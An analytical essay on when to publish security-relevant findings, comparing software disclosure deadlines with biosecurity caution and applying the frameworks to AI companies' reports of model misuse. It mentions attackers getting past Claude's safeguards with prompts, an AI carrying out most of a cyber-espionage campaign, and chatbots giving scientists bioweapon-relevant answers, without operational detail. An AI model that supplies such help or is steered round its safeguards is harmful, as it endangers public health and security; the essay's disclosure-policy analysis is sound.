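People who study computer security often find these norms strange. In their field, researchers break into systems to improve them and publish detailed accounts of how they did it. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who moved into biosecurity, compared the two fields in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023). A researcher who finds a flaw in a program typically tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. The deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, and over the years such pressure has helped establish an expectation that companies will fix flaws promptly. Other programmers learn to avoid the same mistake, and users can usually protect themselves fairly easily.

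No vendor can patch a weakness in the human immune system. A specific remedy such as a vaccine can take years, and a general one may not exist. Kaufman asks readers to imagine a world full of automated cars and surgical robots in which computer security had never developed as a field and nobody remembered how the software worked. Introducing a culture of full disclosure there would be disastrous. Given these constraints, he considers the caution in effective-altruist biosecurity about right, though he regrets it. He adds that biologists who grew up worrying about natural outbreaks are even more open than computer security researchers, because natural outbreaks involve no adversary who could use what they publish.

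Software that screens DNA orders falls under both biosecurity and cybersecurity. In *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, Millett (2024) writes that a countdown to publication might be useful for an ordinary bug in such software, if the developer can distribute a fix in time. The US cybersecurity agency may publish a flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor. But a flaw that would let someone obtain dangerous genetic material may take much longer to fix, or be impossible to fix. Millett also warns against testing a suspected weakness without the operator's consent, and against making a real biological hazard to prove a point.

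Millett admits it is much harder to say what a finder should do instead, because no reliable system exists for reporting such problems. Without a deadline, a company may also have little reason to act. In 2006 journalists ordered fragments of a viral genome to show how poor the screening was, and even Bakerlee and Alexanian think this disclosure probably did more good than harm. The companies could fix the weakness by changing their procedures, and whether somebody can fix a problem seems to matter more than whether it is biological.

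### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) turn this kind of comparison into a general framework for judging whether publishing a piece of research would help attackers more than defenders. They also name the factors that determine this.

| Factor | Whom it concerns | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession | Both sides | Would they get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another? |
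| Absorption and application capacity | Both sides | Will they read and understand it, what else would they need, and can they turn defensive knowledge to attack or the reverse? |
| Resources for solution-finding | Defenders | How many more people would work on a solution? |
| Availability of effective solutions | Defenders | Can anyone remove the weakness, or at least detect an attack in time? |
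| Difficulty or cost of propagating the solution | Defenders | Can one organisation apply it centrally, or must many people change what they do? |

A software flaw does well on most of these criteria. Attackers may well find the flaw themselves, and the vendor can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Flaws in physical locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

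Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the greatest danger comes from attackers in what they call a Goldilocks zone, who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it. One of the anonymous experts had argued that capable adversaries can already read the literature and incapable ones could do nothing with it, which overlooks this middle group. The size of the group depends on the form of the disclosure. A scientific insight helps experts who could not quite have reached it themselves, while working code also helps people with much less skill.

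The norms also exclude a common argument for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same result. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This prevents them from using one another as an excuse, but the rule is demanding for a scientist who knows that a rival's paper is coming out next week and that silence will achieve nothing.

The framework was a response to a dispute in AI. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text-writing model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company and its critics both borrowed their arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison between the two fields was misleading, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch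 can remove people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a theory about which factors to weigh, but they did not measure any of them, and they left out the other benefits of open science. A later argument by Bakerlee and Alexanian points to cases where disclosure in AI may work better than Shevlane and Dafoe expected. When tests examine whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, the developers can change those models in response, much as a software vendor can fix its product, at least while they control access to the models. The published tests also mostly concern known dangers.

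*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) addresses who should weigh the risks of disclosure. Under its procedure, written for a biosecurity centre at the research organisation RAND, researchers score the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales. The two scores place a project in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Most projects can go ahead, some must leave out methods or data, and a few may have to stop. An independent body reviews the judgements throughout. The scores are still guesses about what an unknown attacker would do, but others can at least see and dispute them.

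## How the arguments are applied to reports of AI misuse

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) offered the dispute over gain-of-function research as a model for how the AI field might decide what to publish. Anthropic's threat report of 10 September 2026 shows how one company now makes such decisions, and the report treats biology quite differently from ordinary crime.

### What Anthropic printed and what it left out

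For several of its cyber cases, Anthropic publishes indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses that attackers used. It does the same for a fraud in which an app studio ran more than 20 dating apps populated mostly by AI personas posing as people. At least 25,000 people talked to these personas in two weeks. Anthropic lists the studio's domains and app names, and says it included only infrastructure that the studio controlled and that would be useful to others. It gave the indicators related to the app stores directly to Apple and Google.

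The five biological cases have no such list. They involve scientists who used Claude for work that, in Anthropic's view, could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic writes that it is withholding the institutions, countries, specific biological agents and research techniques. It does withhold the institutions and countries, but it names chikungunya (a mosquito-borne virus), avian influenza and the orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox) in the paragraph before that statement. Perhaps "specific biological agents" means only strains and individual toxins, which Anthropic mostly leaves unnamed.

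Anthropic says it made the omissions to protect the people involved. They are working scientists, the company does not claim that they intended harm, and identifying them or their laboratories could expose them to harm. This reason has little to do with information hazards, and it would explain why Anthropic names the viruses but not the institutions. But Anthropic also says that the chikungunya work was intended for a military research institute, and a specialist who knows the virus and the type of institute may be able to guess the laboratory.

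Anthropic does not discuss attention hazard, the first hazard to consider here under Bostrom's typology. An attacker learns almost nothing from the name of a well-known virus, but Anthropic also explains what might make chikungunya attractive as a weapon. The attention hazard from this explanation is probably small, since anyone able to act on it is likely to have thought of it already.

### Whether outsiders can judge the biological cases

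Volz's *New York Times* article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, includes comments from two outside experts who read the report before its release. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, described "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. He wanted companies to limit such capable tools to trusted researchers. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, said the findings were real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build harmful pathogens.

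Weber went further than Anthropic, whose head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone intended the chikungunya research for weapons. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) that nobody could determine from the cases how, if at all, the research was related to a state weapons programme. The pathogens were ordinary public health threats, and the American military also sponsors research on infectious diseases. Another expert, who asked not to be named, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate scientists trying to get the same help as their colleagues in the United States and Europe.

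Koblentz said he would want to examine the researcher's publications, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Anthropic withheld the names needed to check nearly all of this. Withholding them protects the scientists from exposure but also prevents outsiders from clearing them. Meanwhile, a national newspaper has published Weber's description of the scientists as weapons developers, which readers cannot check.

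### The espionage report of November 2025

Ten months earlier, security researchers had criticised Anthropic for withholding the wrong details. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group of hackers, whom the company linked to the Chinese state, used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The report describes the operation in six phases, including which tasks the AI performed and where a person had to approve the next step, but it contains no indicators of compromise.

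CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that the British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes others who objected that they could verify very little of it. The article contrasts it with a report from the previous month by the security firm Volexity, which also concerned suspected Chinese hackers using AI but included indicators. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted specifics such as prompts, code samples and failures, because defenders would find it harder to learn from the case without them.

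Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. CyberScoop quotes no further reason. The September 2026 report is closer to what the critics asked for, though it is unclear whether they influenced it.

Neither side used Bostrom's terms, but they fit the dispute well. Anthropic released the idea and something of a template but withheld the data, much as the American advisory board first recommended for the bird flu papers. The board's reasoning does not apply to indicators, because a list of the hackers' domains would not have helped anyone carry out an attack, while the withheld bird flu methods might have helped someone make a virus. The reasoning does apply to the prompts that Easterly wanted, because the group had used some of them to get past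 Claude's safeguards.

The outline itself may have done some harm. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that the operating model it had documented the previous November had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. This spread would be expected whether or not attackers had copied the report. Anthropic had predicted that the techniques would spread, researchers at New York University had built a similar system earlier in 2025, and free software now provides much of the same machinery. Anthropic may be the only organisation that could find out whether attackers copied the report, since it can search their conversations with Claude for signs that they had read it.

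### The transcripts given to the *New York Times*

Biologists who test chatbots face a similar problem, because the best evidence that a chatbot gives dangerous answers is the answers themselves. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, published in April 2026, drew on more than a dozen conversations that scientists had shared with the newspaper. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provided several and held back others that he considered too dangerous. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test its product, described one session but asked the newspaper to withhold the pathogen's name and other specifics, for fear of inspiring an attack. He also refused to name the chatbot, but only because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker.

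The newspaper reported other conversations in outline. The article mentions that one chatbot ranked livestock diseases by the economic damage they could do, but it does not list the diseases. Omitting them was sensible, since the list would save an attacker time. Elsewhere the newspaper gave more detail. It named one means of dispersal, although Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who had been shown the transcripts by the newspaper, thought that this kind of logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan.

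Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the chats lacked enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that the information in some of them was publicly available, and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between plausible text and what a person would need to act. The newspaper had consulted seven experts in virology and biosecurity, and one, Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins, found some of the proposed strategies creative and realistic. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could make a virus but was concerned about what experienced people might do with AI.

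Readers cannot settle this disagreement without the transcripts. The companies' position implies that printing them would do little harm, but Esvelt, who most wants the public to worry, thinks parts of the evidence are too dangerous to print. He and other scientists told The New York Times that they feared giving bad actors a road map, but hoped public scrutiny would push companies to make their products safer. Google replied that the information was already public. Bostrom's argument about attention hazards implies that this reply is weakest for a ranking, which can draw attention to particular items even when the facts about them are public.

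### The case for more detail

Anthropic publishes its cases partly so that other developers can recognise similar activity on their own platforms. This is a good reason to share the details with those developers, but Anthropic could do that privately. Public release has to be justified by its use to people outside the industry, who want to check companies' claims or base policy on them.

David Stiefel made the policy argument in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. He wrote that debates about AI and biology often begin and end with hypotheticals, but a major developer had now documented what people actually tried to do. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, also credited Anthropic for publishing, but pointed out that it had done so voluntarily. He told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How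 AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. A regulator could provide that assurance without publishing any details of misuse, so Inglesby's argument supports outside review more than longer misuse reports.

The best evidence that companies withhold too much comes from the tests they run on their own models. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, examined what eight developers had published about such tests. Four had apparently published nothing. Even Anthropic, the most forthcoming, left out basic information. In one trial, it compared plans for acquiring a bioweapon made by people who had Claude's help with plans made by people who had only the internet. The internet-only group scored 25%,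 and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score, or 125%. That is impossible if the scale stops at 100%, and Anthropic had not stated the maximum score.

No attacker would benefit from knowing the top of a marking scale. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy about these tests is probably valid, but think information hazards are unlikely to fully explain it. They point out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, and that readers have to take the results on trust. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues later proposed a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). They drew it up with 23 experts so that third parties could see whether a developer has disclosed enough for them to assess a test's rigour.

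Ho and Berg wrote about tests, but their complaint also applies to misuse reports. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave the bird flu researcher in its second biological case limited uplift, mostly clerical. Anthropic could explain how it reached that estimate, and how confident it is, without naming a virus or a person.

### The case for less detail

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, borrows directly from Bostrom. Its March 2025 issue brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, warns that reports on biological tests may create information and attention hazards by making people more aware of how they could misuse AI. Relman expressed the same fear in his request to the newspaper. Atanda and colleagues offer a historical example, al-Qaeda's anthrax programme of 2001, which relied on articles in scientific journals. The programme never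 achieved the large-scale release it was aiming for, so the example doesn't show that journal articles are enough to carry one out.

The best justification for treating the dating apps and the viruses differently is probably Kaufman's point that vendors can patch software but not human biology, though none of these participants mentions it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has similarly said that, of the risks from AI in general, biology worries him most, partly because it is so difficult to defend against.

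Anthropic's control over its own models was of limited help in the chikungunya case, because the platform's operator regained access to Claude within days of the company's ban. Shevlane and Dafoe had cautioned that disclosure norms vary too much between fields to assume that one field's norms will suit AI. Anthropic's report suggests that AI itself may need more than one set of norms, since the right amount of detail to publish depends on what people are using the model to attack.

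### Tiered disclosure

The usual compromise is tiered disclosure, in which a company publishes some details, shares others with vetted parties and keeps the rest private. The table below shows how the Frontier Model Forum sorts the information from a biological test. Items in the last column may move to a more restricted tier, or occasionally a less restricted one, depending on the results.

| Tier | Who sees it | Usual contents | Contents that depend on the results |
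|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone | Research question; scientific domain; general methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of the participants; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, other developers, trusted researchers | Detailed methods | Full threat models (who might attack, and how); detailed analysis; ways in which testers enhanced the model |
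| 3. Private | Those responsible for safeguards, such as the developer | Training data; private datasets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

The scheme is deliberately cautious and allows wider sharing only when there is high confidence that the information will not create a hazard. For instance, a developer should publish a sample question but remove the virus's name. It can share a weakness more widely after fixing it or after a set period, perhaps 12 months, similar to the disclosure deadlines in computer security. Some of the experts consulted wanted more openness whenever a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to be able to check such claims.

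In their working paper for RAND, Atanda and colleagues use questions instead of categories. Before a project begins, researchers say whether it might reveal a new hazard or amplify an existing one, who could exploit the information and how severe the harm would be. They also list the benefits that would be lost by restricting the information, including any unrelated to security. Within eight weeks of starting, they complete a second form, in which they score the likelihood of misuse and consider whether anyone could prevent it, detect it early or trace it to the culprit. They answer all the questions again before publication. Managers make the final decision and consult the independent reviewers when a case seems to need them.

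### The bird flu case under both schemes

Neither group designed its scheme for misuse reports, but both can be tested on Anthropic's bird flu case. Over several weeks, a researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude exchanged thousands of messages with it about adapting the virus to mammals. Under the Forum's tiers, the public would learn that the work was in virology, which models the researcher used, how much Anthropic thinks the models helped and how uncertain that estimate is. The detailed research plan would go to trusted networks, and any unfixed weakness in Claude's safeguards would stay private.

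A strict reading of the Forum's guidance would also require removing the words "avian influenza", since the Forum recommends removing the name of the virus in a sample question. This seems excessive when the two best-known papers on the subject have been in print since 2012. The Forum has no category for the researcher's identity, which Anthropic took the most care to withhold, because the guidance was written with tests in mind, and their participants are volunteers, not suspects.

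Under the RAND scheme, a reviewer might give Anthropic's account a 1 for likelihood, because the few people who could use it can already read the 2012 papers, and a 5 for impact, because the harm could be a pandemic. Atanda and colleagues warn that their matrix is least reliable for this combination. The lowest likelihood score covers both a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance. If the pandemic would kill ten million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths at 0.01% and 100,000 at 1%. Their plain questions are more useful here than the scores. If Anthropic had asked what benefit readers would lose without the virus's name, it would at least have had to choose between naming the virus and promising not to.

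Redaction failed in 2012 because nobody had a workable way to share the missing details. The industry has partly solved this problem for weaknesses in AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which member companies tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the main channel was in place by February 2026, and the Forum planned to use it for material too sensitive to publish. The recipients are few, already know one another, and are the people who can repair the models.

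The biological details are no easier to share than they were in Geneva. If the researcher's messages had mentioned a dangerous mutation that nobody else had considered, surveillance laboratories in every country with bird flu would have a reason to want to know about it. The Forum's channel does not reach those laboratories. Anthropic could tell a government, but one expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted warned that information is very difficult to control once a government has it, even when the government shares it only with those who need to know.

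Tiers also do little to help an outside critic such as Koblentz, who would have to join a trusted network to see the evidence and might then be unable to discuss it. Independent reviewers could help if they saw the names and the full research plans, then said publicly whether the evidence supported the company's account. Weber and Monarez came close to filling that role in September, but Volz does not say whether either saw anything beyond the report.
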